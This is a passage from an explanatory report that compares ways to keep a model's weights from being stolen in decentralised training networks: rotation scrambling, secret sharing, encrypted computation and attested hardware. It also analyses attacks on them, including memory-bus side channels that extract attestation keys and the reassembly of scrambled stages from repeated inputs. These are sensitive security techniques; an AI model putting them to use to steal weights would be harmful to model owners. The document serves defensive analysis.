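Singh tested this on transformers that computed the same function but differed by a rotation inside their attention blocks, the parts that relate words to each other. They kept computing the same function when trained with gradient descent, but with Adam they began to differ at the first update, and by the end of training the matrices that compare words differed by 56 per cent. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that Adam trained a small GPT-2 model significantly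 worse after a rotation that mixed weights from the entire network. Neither experiment rotated the weights at stage boundaries, as the designers do, so neither shows how much worse a scrambled network would perform with Adam.

Requiring a special optimiser is less of a burden than it would have been a few years ago. *Isotropic Curvature Model for Understanding Deep Learning Optimization* (2025) says Muon is becoming the standard choice for language models in industry, and Singh shows that a version of Adam with one shared average for all weights would also work. But *NorMuon* (2025) notes that developers typically use Muon only for the weight matrices of the hidden layers and keep Adam for the parts that read words in and score them at the end. Those parts are in the first and last stages, and a network could prevent the transforms from affecting them by placing at least one other layer between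 them and the stage boundary.

### Skip connections tie a stage to both neighbours

A plain stage has one group of weights that depends on the boundary before it and another that depends on the boundary after it, so an attacker can combine groups copied at different times. Suppose they copy stages 3 and 4 of a finished model at step 5, and stages 4 and 5 at step 90. They can use the front part of stage 4 from step 5, which fits stage 3, and its back part from step 90, which fits stage 5. The weights in the middle are the same in both copies. By repeating this, the attacker can assemble the model from pairs of neighbouring stages copied at very different times. Long and colleagues call this partial incompatibility.

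Transformers are harder to take apart because they contain skip connections, which add a block's input directly to its output. If the input arrives with a rotation of 150° and the output must leave with a rotation of 40°, the two cannot be added directly. The node needs an extra matrix on the skip connection that turns the input by −110°. This matrix depends on the transforms at both boundaries, and an attacker cannot split it into a front part and a back part. Unless the attacker has the bridge matrices for both sides, the stage then fits only neighbours from the same time step, which the designers call full incompatibility.

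Ashkboos and colleagues needed the same extra matrix when they used a different rotation for each block of a model. For them it was a drawback, because the model has to multiply by it every time it runs. The protected network also does this extra computation, but the matrix is what forces an attacker to collect all the stages at nearly the same time.

### The coalition's chance with scrambling

Long and colleagues estimate how likely a coalition is to collect a compatible set. As in the unprotected case, they assume that the network randomly reassigns all nodes at every time step. They also assume that a coalition knows the transforms between adjacent steps, so it can convert pieces from the steps immediately before and after a given step to fit that step. With full incompatibility, it therefore has to collect all S stages within three consecutive time steps.

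This overestimates the coalition, because in the rotation example the attacker copied the two stages within three steps and still lacked the 50° rotation.

In three steps, the network makes 3R draws for each stage, so the coalition's chance of holding a given stage at least once is

q = 1 − (1 − p)^(3R)

The chance of holding all of them is q^S. An attack that lasts T steps contains T − 2 stretches of three consecutive steps, and the coalition needs to succeed in one of them:

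P(full incompatibility) = 1 − (1 − q^S)^(T−2) ≈ (T − 2)(3pR)^S

With partial incompatibility, the coalition needs each pair of neighbouring stages within three steps, but it can collect different pairs at different times. There are S − 1 pairs:

P(partial incompatibility) = [1 − (1 − q²)^(T−2)]^(S−1) ≈ [(T − 2)(3pR)²]^(S−1)

T is inside the power in the unprotected formula, (pRT)^S, and in the formula for partial incompatibility. An attacker who stays twice as long in an unprotected network of 32 stages therefore multiplies a small chance of success by about four billion. With full incompatibility, T is outside the power, so staying twice as long only doubles the chance.

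For 32 stages with ten replicas each and an attack of 10,000 steps, the full formulas give the following results:

| Coalition's share p | No scrambling | Partial incompatibility | Full incompatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.999 | 9 × 10⁻³⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁷ |
| 0.001 | above 0.999 | 0.995 | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| 0.01 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0.03 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.0008 |
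| 0.05 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.99 |

When the attacker controls 0.1 per cent of the nodes (p = 0.001), partial incompatibility gives almost no protection against an attack of this length, while full incompatibility makes it practically impossible for the attack to succeed. Full incompatibility also fails when the attacker controls 5 per cent of the nodes.

The designers say that the chance of success stays small even for very large T if 3pR is below about 0.2. This is true for a model with 32 stages, but not for one with ten, at the lower end of the range they expect. With ten stages and 3pR at 0.2, the chance is about 4 per cent after a million steps, and success is practically certain after a billion.

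Adding replicas also weakens the protection. If each of the 32 stages has 100 replicas and p is 0.01, both still within the expected range, the coalition has a 20 per cent chance in every stretch of three steps. A network that grows by adding replicas would have to lower p at the same time.

### What changes when nodes keep their stages

The 0.99 figure for a 5 per cent coalition is too high even on the formula's own assumptions. The formula treats the 9,998 three-step stretches as independent, although neighbouring ones share two steps. Counting only the 3,333 stretches that do not overlap gives a chance of 0.77.

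The larger problem is the assumption that all nodes change places at every step. Long and colleagues want the opposite. In their design, a node keeps its stage once it has one. This rule and the two-step wait should prevent the rapid switching that produces the 0.99. If the network assigns the nodes only once, the chance that a 5 per cent coalition gets all 32 stages is

[1 − (1 − 0.05)^10]^32 ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹³

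The gap is so large because the formula raises the chance for a single stage to the 32nd power. With one draw per slot, the coalition has a 40 per cent chance of holding a given stage. Three draws less than double this, to 79 per cent, but they raise the chance of holding all 32 stages from 2 × 10⁻¹³ to 4 × 10⁻⁴. Over 10,000 steps, the coalition can then expect about four successes. If all its nodes instead left together, waited and returned to random slots 10,000 times, its total chance of success would be about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

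A 5 per cent coalition is also hard to reconcile with the other assumptions. In a pool of 10,000 nodes, it would own 500 machines, more than the 320 slots in the network, so it could run the whole training job alone. The paper rules this out by assuming any coalition has far fewer nodes than there are slots. In a pool of 400 nodes, it would own only 20 machines and could never hold 32 stages at once, but the pool would be too small for the formula, which treats the draws as independent.

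Scrambling reduces the value of files that former members kept, because they no longer fit the current ones. A buyer therefore needs a willing seller among the current holders of every stage. Scrambling does not protect against people who together hold all the stages at the same time and agree to share them, since files from the same time step fit together.

### Nodes that keep the transforms

The construction depends on nodes deleting each transform after they use it. The network cannot check that they do, just as it cannot check whether someone has copied a file. The replicas of a stage must also stay identical, so they all need the same transform. With ten replicas per stage, 20 nodes receive each transform M, and it survives if any one of them keeps a copy.

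The probability formulas only partly account for this. They assume that the coalition knows the transforms between adjacent steps, but treat those from longer periods as lost. Long and colleagues do not calculate what happens if a coalition's nodes stay in place and save everything they receive. The construction implies, however, that such a node sees every transform at its own boundaries for as long as it stays. Its records can supply bridge matrices that span many steps, so some pieces that the formulas count as incompatible would fit.

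The rule that nodes keep their stages therefore prevents the coalition from moving quickly through the model, but it also gives each of its nodes a longer, unbroken record of the transforms. The chance of 10⁻⁴⁵ for a coalition with a thousandth of the nodes applies only if it keeps no more than the formula allows. A patient coalition that saves everything has a higher chance, but the paper does not estimate how much higher.

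## Secret sharing, encrypted computation and attested hardware

More than thirty years ago, cryptographers who wanted to protect signing keys and other long-lived secrets faced the problem of pieces leaking over time. Their defence also changes the pieces regularly, and they proved how little an attacker can learn from pieces of different ages. The proof depends on dividing a secret in a way that is quite different from cutting a model into layers.

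### Pieces that reveal nothing on their own

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to split a secret into n shares so that any k of them recover it, while k − 1 reveal nothing. The number k is called the threshold. He began with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. This would take 462 ordinary padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

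Shamir's method needs only one number per person. It uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on. Suppose the secret is 5 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. All arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and gets the line

f(x) = 5 + 3x

The secret is the line's value at x = 0, and the three shares are its values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Anyone with shares 1 and 2 can see that the line rises by 3 per step and go back one step from 8 to get the secret, 5. Shares 1 and 3 differ by 6 over two steps, which gives the same slope and the same secret.

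Someone with only share 1 knows just that the line passes through 8 at x = 1. Exactly one such line exists for each of the 17 possible secrets. Its slope is 8 if the secret is 0, 7 if the secret is 1, and so on. Because the dealer chose the slope at random, all 17 secrets remain equally likely, and no amount of computing power can narrow them down.

A stage of a model consists of real weights, so an attacker with 28 of 32 stages has most of the model. With secret sharing, an attacker one share short of the threshold learns nothing about the weights. This requires more storage, however, because each share is as large as the secret. If 20 nodes share a 16-gigabyte model this way, each has to store 16 gigabytes.

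The holders can refresh their shares by adding a random line that is zero at x = 0, such as 6x. The new line, 5 + 9x, has the same secret, but the shares become 14, 6 and 15. An attacker who copied share 1 before the change and share 2 after it has 8 and 6. The line through these points falls by 2 per step, so it gives 10 at x = 0 instead of the secret, 5.

This attacker always gets s − 2b, where s is the secret and b is the slope of the added line. Here that is 5 − 12 = −7, which is 10 modulo 17. Since b is random, the result is equally likely to be any of the 17 numbers, whatever the secret is. Shamir had already noted that frequent changes of this kind stop stolen pieces from accumulating.

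### An attacker who moves from machine to machine

*How To Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) gave the first formal model of an attacker that moves between machines. A virus controls a fixed fraction of the machines in each round and can move to different ones in the next, so over time it may visit every machine in the network. When it leaves a machine, that machine restarts with clean software and new random numbers. An attacker who holds stage 2 today and stage 3 next week behaves in much the same way.

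In Ostrovsky and Yung's scheme, the machines jointly refresh the shares, and the honest ones erase the old shares. Ostrovsky and Yung outline a proof that the secret stays safe if the fraction of infected machines remains below a certain constant, even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. They construct a simulator, a program that has no access to the secret but produces almost exactly the messages and memory contents the attacker sees. If a program can produce these without the secret, an attacker cannot extract the secret from them.

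Ostrovsky and Yung state that protection against such an attacker is impossible unless the machines can erase parts of their memory. The machines must also keep exchanging messages, because even a short pause gives the attacker time to gather enough shares.

Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues (1995), in *Proactive Secret Sharing*, turned the idea into a more practical protocol. They divide time into periods, such as a day or a week, and the servers refresh their shares at the start of each:

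1. Each server draws its own random polynomial (a line, a parabola or a higher curve, depending on the threshold) that is zero at x = 0.
2. It sends every other server the value of that polynomial at the other server's position.
3. Each server adds all the values it receives to its share, then erases the old share and the values.

Further steps let the servers detect one that sends false values, and rebuild a lost share without showing it to anyone except its owner. If a secret has to last for five years and the servers refresh their shares weekly, an attacker has one week, instead of five years, to break into enough of them.

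In the example with three people, the holder of share 1 sees it change from 8 to 14, can work out that the added line was 6x, and can then update an old copy of share 2. Herzberg and colleagues allow for this by counting a server that the attacker controls during a refresh as compromised in both periods. The attacker then has two shares from the same period, which meets the threshold, so the theorem no longer guarantees any protection.

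The theorem covers an attacker who, in every period, controls fewer servers than the threshold and fewer than half of all servers. If all servers follow the protocol and their messages stay secret, this attacker learns nothing. If some servers cheat, the guarantee also depends on the strength of the encryption and signatures. The servers need a common clock, a broadcast channel that reaches everyone and a way to remove an intruder by restarting a machine. Home computers on the public internet do not have a reliable common clock, but *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, describes a refreshing protocol that works without one and proves it correct.

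### Why the theorem does not cover scrambled weights

The transforms that Long and colleagues fold into neighbouring stages resemble the line 6x. Both change the pieces, leave the whole as it was and spoil any combination of old and new. But the proof for secret sharing starts from shares that carry no information about the secret, and this is not true of scrambled weights. If V is a weight matrix and M is a rotation, then

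(VM)(VM)ᵀ = VMMᵀVᵀ = VVᵀ

where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. Anyone who copies VM can therefore calculate the length of every row of the original matrix and the angle between any two rows. A proof that the attacker learns nothing is impossible for such a scheme. The most that anyone could prove is that joining the pieces takes an impractical amount of computation, and this would require an assumption about how hard the underlying mathematical problem is.

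Long and colleagues assume an honest majority of participants and rely on tests of several attacks. Herzberg and colleagues make a similar assumption but derive a theorem from it.

The two schemes also differ in what happens when a member secretly keeps data it should have deleted. In proactive secret sharing, a server that keeps its old shares counts as one compromised server, and the secret is safe as long as not too many servers are compromised. But a single node that keeps a transform preserves it, even if most members are honest.

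### A threshold counts names

Shamir suggested that a company could give its president three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one. If a cheque needs three shares, the president can sign alone. A Sybil attacker who joins under three names gets the same power, because any three shares are enough, no matter who holds them.

Suppose a network draws a committee of n nodes at random and gives each one share of a secret. If the attacker owns a fraction p of a large pool, the chance that they get at least k shares is

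P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i members out of n. The table uses a committee of 21 with a threshold of 11, in a network with 9,000 honest members who each run one node.

| Attacker's names | Share of the pool | Chance in one committee | Chance at least once in 10,000 committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 474 | 5% | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.013 |
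| 2,250 | 20% | 0.001 | above 0.999 |
| 3,857 | 30% | 0.026 | above 0.999 |

An attacker who goes from 474 names to 1,000 becomes a thousand times more likely to reach the threshold, and going to 2,250 multiplies the likelihood by almost another thousand. If names cost nothing, the threshold offers no protection. The last column also shows why a network should not replace its committee more often than necessary. Each replacement gives the attacker a new draw, whereas refreshing the shares of the same 21 members does not.

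A higher threshold makes theft harder. With a threshold of 16, an attacker with 30 per cent of the pool has a 1.7 in 100,000 chance per committee of obtaining the secret. But the secret is unavailable whenever six or more members are offline, and the same attacker has a 64 per cent chance of holding at least six seats, enough to block access.

### Computing on shares

Any committee node that reassembled the model to run it would have a complete copy. With multi-party computation, the nodes run the model on their shares and never assemble the weights.

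The simplest version splits each number between two servers, as two random parts that add up to it. Still modulo 17, a weight of 5 might be split into 8 and 14, and an input of 3 into 12 and 8. To add the numbers, each server adds its own parts. The first gets 3 and the second gets 5, which add up to the correct answer, 8.

Multiplication is harder because each server would need numbers that only the other one has. The servers therefore use a triple, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c, already split between them. They tell each other only the differences w − a and x − b, where w is the weight and x the input, and then use the identity

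wx = c + (w − a)b + (x − b)a + (w − a)(x − b)

With a = 2 and b = 7, c is 14 and the differences are 3 and 13. The right-hand side is 14 + 21 + 26 + 39 = 100, which is 15 modulo 17, the product of 5 and 3. Each server can calculate its part of this sum alone. The differences reveal nothing because a and b are random, but the servers need a fresh triple for every multiplication.

The same identity works for whole matrices, so the servers can run a transformer layer as follows:

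1. They multiply the shared activations by the shared weights to get three lists for each word, called the query, key and value.
2. They multiply queries by keys to score how relevant each word is to the others.
3. They turn the scores into proportions with a function called softmax.
4. They use the proportions to mix the values, and pass the result through the remaining weight matrices and another curved function.

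At the end of the last layer, both servers send their shares of the answer to the user, who adds them up.

The matrix products take fairly little work, but softmax and the other curved functions need exponentials, divisions or comparisons, which take many additions and multiplications. A newer technique, function secret sharing, reduces the communication between servers for these steps by giving each server a special key in advance. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports that two servers, each with one professional graphics card, took 3.0 seconds to process 128 tokens (words or parts of words) with BERT-large, a language model with about 340 million weights. The servers exchanged 2.4 gigabytes of data and used 37 gigabytes of keys.

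That is about 19 megabytes of traffic and 290 megabytes of keys per token. A four-stage pipeline for a much larger model, with 8 billion weights, sends only about 25 kilobytes per token. On a 100-megabit-per-second home connection, the traffic for one BERT-large pass would take over three minutes and the keys another 49 minutes.

Earlier systems were slower. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) collects older results of five to eight minutes per token for models with 7 billion weights, and up to 285 gigabytes of traffic for one system. The newer figures are much better, but they are for a model about a twentieth of that size.

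Speed also depends on how much the servers trust each other. A server can ruin the result by changing its shares unless the protocol includes checks. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a protocol that attaches a secret tag to each value and runs the checks in a protected hardware module. In tests on a local network, the computation stopped within 0.65 milliseconds when a graphics card altered a value. The protocol is safe against cheating servers as long as the machine's owner cannot break the module.

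With two servers, someone who owns both has the whole model. If a network picked the pair at random, an attacker with 10 per cent of the nodes would get both servers once in a hundred draws, compared with about once in 740,000 for the committee of 21. Larger groups are possible. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) tests groups of 11 to 63 parties on 11 cloud servers, with some tests run over a simulated connection of 100 megabits per second. It uses packed secret sharing, which puts several numbers into one polynomial to save work.

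### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a single machine calculate with numbers it cannot read. The user encrypts a prompt, the machine runs the model on the encrypted prompt, and the user decrypts the answer. Systems that run language models this way usually use CKKS, a scheme that packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and can add them, multiply them and shift them to other positions. Each multiplication uses up part of a limited budget, which is 13 levels in *Cachemir* (2026). When the budget runs out, the machine has to renew the ciphertext with a slow operation called bootstrapping.

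Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, ran all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B on encrypted data. In each layer, the server multiplies the encrypted activations by seven unencrypted weight matrices. To compute the attention scores, it multiplies two encrypted matrices. CKKS cannot calculate softmax or a square root, so the server replaces such functions with polynomials that are accurate within a certain range. Fan and colleagues chose the ranges from sample texts and added a safety margin, but note that the samples cannot guarantee every future input will fall within them.

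A 128-token prompt took 366 seconds on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics card. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for a prompt of the same length on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Smaller models have sped up even more. BERT-Base took about ten minutes with the earlier system THOR, and *TurboFHE* cut this to 25 seconds on one card and 5 seconds on eight newer cards.

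These times are for reading a prompt, where most of the work is shared across 128 tokens and the total comes to 0.74 seconds per token on one H100. A model writes its answer one token at a time, so the work can't be shared in this way. *MOAI* (2026) lists amortised times for one encrypted token in Llama 3 8B that add up to 24 seconds per layer, or about 13 minutes for the whole model. The large matrices in the second half of each layer take up three-quarters of this time.

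More machines help only if they have fast connections. Eight RTX 4090 consumer cards in one computer took 35.5 seconds for the 128-token prompt, compared with 133 seconds for one card. Each of the eight had a link of 15.8 gigabytes per second, over a thousand times faster than the home connection above.

All of these systems also leave the model's weights exposed to theft by the server. They encrypt the user's prompt, but the server has the weights in readable form, and Fan and colleagues state explicitly that they do not protect the weights. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) describes the alternative, in which the server holds encrypted weights. The server then has to multiply two encrypted numbers wherever it now multiplies an encrypted number by a readable one, and *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026)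 warns that this takes substantially more computation.

Encrypted weights also take up a lot of space. With the settings in *Cachemir*, a ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers and can be as large as 29 megabytes, so 8 billion weights could fill 7 terabytes instead of 16 gigabytes. A network could use smaller ciphertexts, but these allow fewer multiplications before they must be renewed.

Somebody must also hold the decryption key. The answers are encrypted under the same key as the weights, so anyone who can decrypt an answer can also decrypt the model. The network would have to share the key among a committee that jointly decrypts each answer and refuses to decrypt anything else. A Sybil attacker could then ignore the machines that run the model and try to win 11 of the committee's 21 seats.

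### Chips that keep secrets from other software

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor. A program inside it works on unencrypted data, but the chip encrypts everything the program stores in the computer's memory, so other software on the machine cannot read it. Intel sells this technology as SGX and TDX, AMD as SEV-SNP and Nvidia as Confidential Computing.

A network that splits a model could use it like this:

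1. A new node starts the network's published program in the protected area.
2. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it with its attestation key, for which the manufacturer vouches.
3. The network checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the published program.
4. If they match, the network sends the stage in encrypted form, and only the program in the protected area can decrypt it.

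The machine's owner can contribute computing power without being able to copy the weights. The program running on the machine could delete old shares or transforms, which other networks have to trust their members to do. It would also stop members who collude under their real names, since none of them would have a readable file to trade.

The protection reduces speed only slightly. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured 4 to 8 per cent lower throughput on an H100, and the loss shrank as workloads grew. Consumer graphics cards do not offer this mode, and most of the machines in the training run that Avraham and colleagues describe used them. *SecureInfer* (2025) keeps only the most sensitive parts of a model in an Intel SGX area and runs the rest on an ordinary graphics card. It generates 8.4 tokens per second, about half the speed of the graphics card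 alone. The owner can inspect whatever runs on the card, so the secrecy of that part of the model depends on how well the software disguises it.

Attestation proves which program is running on a genuine chip, but not that the program is safe. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes two break-ins in November 2026 at companies that sell access to models in protected hardware. At Phala, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the hardware worked as intended, but the program inside accepted commands to update the model's weights without requiring a password, and an attacker used this to run their own code.

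Volunteer reviewers had noticed in August that NEAR AI's control commands had no password, but they missed the two further errors that made the attack possible. Miller knows of no professional audit of these systems apart from a 2025 audit of software that both companies build on. Even with a perfect fingerprint check, a network could still release its weights to a program with a security flaw.

### When the attacker owns the machine

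Cloud customers use protected hardware so that they do not have to trust a data centre's software or administrators. The data centre's guards still keep outsiders away from the machine. In a decentralised network, the potential attacker has the machine at home and can tamper with it in private for as long as they like.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on servers with DDR5, the current type of memory. As SecurityWeek explains, they put a device between the processor and the memory and recorded the traffic. The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000. Earlier estimates for such equipment were around $170,000.

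Intel and AMD encrypt the memory traffic, but the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The researchers watched for repetitions and recovered secret keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines. The protection on Nvidia's chip relies on the processor next to it. With that processor's attestation key, the researchers could run AI programs on an unprotected graphics card while appearing to use a protected one, without breaking Nvidia's chip directly.

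Two similar attacks on the older DDR4 memory had come out a few weeks earlier. WireTap used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract an attestation key from Intel SGX. Battering RAM used a device costing about $50 and worked against both SGX and SEV-SNP. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) points out that blockchain systems also rely on this hardware, and their members often run their own machines.

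Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the weakness behind TEE.fail, according to SC Media. Both companies regard physical attacks as outside what these products are meant to prevent. This is defensible for a guarded data centre, but people running a network of home computers cannot expect an update to solve the problem.

Some attacks do not require physical access. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted a model's weights by observing encrypted memory, and a 2025 flaw that let attackers load malicious low-level code onto AMD processors. Its timeline shows new breaks every year from 2023 to 2025, so a network would also have to plan for future ones.

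A stolen attestation key lets an attacker pass an ordinary program off as the official one. The network then sends that program a readable stage, so the attacker can again collect the model piece by piece. In the earlier example with 32 stages, they need about 130 placements, so $1,000 of equipment adds less than $8 to the cost of each. The attacker could even use the key to pass off machines that have no protected area. A manufacturer can revoke a key it knows is stolen, but it has no reason to suspect a theft if the attacker collects stages quietly.

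Requiring members to put their machines in guarded data centres would make such attacks harder. It would also exclude the home computers that these networks are meant to use, and give the data centre operators control over who may join.

### Choosing between the methods

The costs in the table come from different models and machines, so they show only rough orders of magnitude.

| Method | What one dishonest member can learn | What the protection depends on | Reported cost |
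|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambling with transforms | The weights of their own stage, and the transforms at its boundaries | Nodes delete old transforms, no coalition holds all stages together, and nobody finds a cheap way to join mismatched pieces | About 3% more time per answer, by the designers' own measurement |
| Multi-party computation on shares | Nothing about the weights | Fewer members than the threshold collude in any period | 3.0 s, 2.4 GB of traffic and 37 GB of keys for 128 tokens, with 340 million weights |
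| Homomorphic encryption | Nothing about the weights, if these are encrypted too | The encryption is sound and the holders of the key do not collude | 94.5 s for 128 tokens with 8 billion readable weights; more if they are encrypted |
| Attested hardware | Nothing, unless they break the chip or find a flaw in the program | Owners cannot attack their own machines | 4–8% lower throughput on a data-centre card |

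Long and colleagues reject cryptographic methods because of the computation and traffic they require. The 2026 measurements support this for a network selling answers from a large model over home connections. The objection may not hold for long, since homomorphic encryption became about four times faster on the same type of card within two months. But 13 minutes per token would have to fall by a factor of several thousand before a user could hold a normal conversation with the model. Training is harder than answering because the weights keep changing.

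Attested hardware is fast enough today, but its guarantee is weakest against an owner who can spend a thousand dollars and an afternoon breaking it. Combining it with transforms would make sense, because the hardware would force ordinary members to delete the transforms. An attacker who broke one machine would get only its stage and the transforms at its boundaries. To assemble the model, the attacker would need broken machines in many stages, either at nearly the same time or for long enough to record the transforms in between.

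## The designers' experiments on joining mismatched pieces

A stage taken from one compromised machine is less useful to an attacker if it is hard to join to stages from other times. Long and colleagues checked that the transforms do not harm an honest network, then used small language models to test how hard the joining is.

### Ten thousand transforms on a finished model

The designers rotated the weights of two published models 10,000 times: Qwen 2.5-0.5B (half a billion weights) and Llama 3.2 1B (a little over a billion). Along the way, they compared each model with its original on text from Wikipedia. With 32-bit numbers, perplexity changed by less than 0.01. The probabilities for each possible next word also hardly changed, with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical, staying below 0.00004.

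Since the error formula guarantees nothing at this precision, the evidence that rotations are harmless there is the measurement, not the theory.

Networks usually use 16-bit numbers because they take half the memory of 32-bit numbers. At that precision the errors grew until the models were unusable. Doing each multiplication with 64-bit numbers does not help if the node then rounds the result to 16 bits, because the next transform starts from the rounded weights. When nodes kept the 64-bit master copy on disk, perplexity stayed flat in every format the designers tried. The copy needs eight bytes per weight, so a node whose stage takes 500 megabytes in 16-bit form needs another 2 gigabytes of disk space.

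At one transform every 30 seconds, 10,000 transforms cover only three and a half days. A network that sells answers for a year would apply about a million. For a 64-bit copy, the formula still limits the error to about one part in 10,000 after a million rotations, so the error is unlikely to become a problem over long service.

### Time, traffic and memory

Long and colleagues report that applying a transform every 30 seconds to Llama 3.2 1B increases the time per answer by about 3 per cent, traffic by 0.1 per cent and graphics card memory use by 10 per cent. The time and traffic figures depend on conditions that a network of home computers would not share.

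The designers measured 0.05 seconds for one change of the weights on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre card. That is 0.17 per cent of 30 seconds. An overhead of 3 per cent would need a pause of 0.9 seconds, 18 times as long, and the paper does not explain the difference. The number of layers may account for it, because Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and the designers ran the whole model on one machine. If 0.05 seconds is the time for a single layer, all 16 take 0.8 seconds, or 2.7 per cent. In a real network, the nodes could change their weights at the same time, and each would then lose only 0.17 per cent.

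Other differences would increase the time again. Drawing a random rotation with 64-bit numbers takes 95 per cent of the 0.05 seconds, and consumer graphics cards are much slower at 64-bit arithmetic than an A100. The computation also grows roughly with the cube of the length of the activation lists, so a model whose lists have 4,096 numbers instead of 2,048 could need eight times as long, or 0.4 seconds per change. A node could avoid most of the delay by drawing the rotation in advance, since the rotation does not depend on the data.

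The reported traffic increase of 0.1 per cent assumes a very fast connection. In the designers' example, a batch of four 1,024-token texts sends 8.4 million numbers across a boundary, and a transform has 4.2 million, half as many. Sending a transform every 30 seconds therefore adds 0.1 per cent only if about 500 batches cross the boundary in that time, which is 68,000 tokens per second through a single pipeline. All the machines in the public training run that Avraham and colleagues describe processed about 170,000 tokens per second together. On a home connection of 100 megabits per second, sending a transform of 32-bit numbers every 30 seconds would use about 4.5 per cent of the capacity. This is 45 times the reported figure, though a network could handle it.

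The extra memory, about 1 gigabyte for the whole model, comes from four additional matrices in each layer. Two of them belong to the normalisation step and are needed only if the transforms stretch the activations, so a network that used only rotations could leave those two out.

### Training while the weights keep changing

Only the transforms change a finished model, but a model in training also has to keep learning. To test this, the designers trained GPT-2, an older language model design, in three sizes. They took the training recipe from a public contest to train the smallest version, with 124 million weights, to a fixed quality on as little text as possible. Each run used the Muon optimiser and 1.9 billion tokens from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The weights changed every half a million tokens, or about 3,800 times per run.

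They compared rotations with transforms that also stretch the activations. The table gives the final perplexity, converted from the losses in the paper. The ratio in the first column is the transform's largest possible stretch divided by its smallest.

| Transforms | GPT-2, smallest | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 26.0 | 23.6 |
| Rotations (ratio 1) | 26.3 | 26.0 | 23.8 |
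| Slight stretching (ratio up to 1.02) | 26.6 | 26.0 | 23.6 |
| Moderate stretching (up to 1.22) | 38.9 | 42.1 | 88.2 |
| Strong stretching (up to 2.72) | 162 | 150 | 169 |

Rotations made no meaningful difference at any model size. The small differences in loss go in both directions and are no larger than the rounding of the published figures would suggest. Moderate stretching ruined the results and hurt the largest model most, which is a bad sign for networks intended to train much larger ones. With strong stretching, training remained stable for at least 100 transforms, then became unstable and failed.

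Applying a transform every 100 training steps added only 1.6 per cent to the training time and less than 1 per cent to the memory used, because calculating the gradients takes far more of both.

These results support the algebra for Muon, but the public run used AdamW, a variant of Adam, which stores values that a node cannot convert when the weights rotate. Avraham and colleagues mention the transforms as an extension of their approach. A network built like theirs would have to switch to a suitable optimiser before it could scramble its weights during training.

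### When the same input passes twice

Long and colleagues considered two ways to join stages from different times. One is to calculate the bridge matrix from the activations that pass through the attacker's nodes.

The rotations from the earlier example show why this could work. The first stage turned its output by 30° at step 1 and by 150° at step 3. Anyone who sees both outputs for the same input can calculate the 120° rotation between them, which is the bridge matrix, without knowing the transforms in between.

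Real activations have more dimensions, so the attacker needs more comparisons. If each list has 2,048 numbers, then 2,048 sufficiently different lists, each seen at both times, determine the bridge matrix. One of the designers' batches contains 4,096 lists, one for each token. With fewer independent lists, many matrices fit the data and the attacker can only estimate the right one. The designers expect good estimates only if the attacker already has nearly enough lists. They concede that a successful attack would bring the excludability ratio close to zero, because solving the equations takes almost no computation compared with training.

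The designers' main defence is that an attacker is unlikely to see the same text at two chosen moments, because the network sends training texts and users' prompts to randomly chosen pipelines. The weights also change during training, so even an identical text then produces different activations.

An attacker could try to force a repetition by holding an earlier stage on both occasions and sending out the same made-up activations each time. To counter this, the designers propose that the network compare a node's output with the stage's earlier outputs and with those of the stage's other replicas. Since the attacker has to send false activations at two widely separated times, the network could expel the node after the first attempt.

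The paper argues for these checks but does not test them. Comparing replicas is the more convincing check, because all replicas of a stage use the same transforms at any given time. Comparing a node with its own past is harder because the transforms rotate the outputs in between, so even honest activations from different times differ number by number. That check would have to use properties that a rotation does not change, such as the lengths of the activation vectors.

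Neither check covers an attacker who is also a customer. In a finished model, the same prompt always produces the same activations apart from the transforms, and anyone can pay to submit a prompt twice. Those activations are genuine, so a search for false ones would not detect the attack. Random routing makes the attack less convenient, because the attacker's node may not receive the prompt, but does not rule it out. Inputs can also repeat without an attacker, since many services put the same instructions in front of every user's text. Long and colleagues do not discuss either case. Their claim that identical inputs are impractical is therefore much stronger for training than for selling answers, which they call the harder case to protect.

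### Retraining pieces that do not fit

An attacker who cannot calculate the bridge matrices can join the mismatched stages and train the result until it works. The designers measured this attack.

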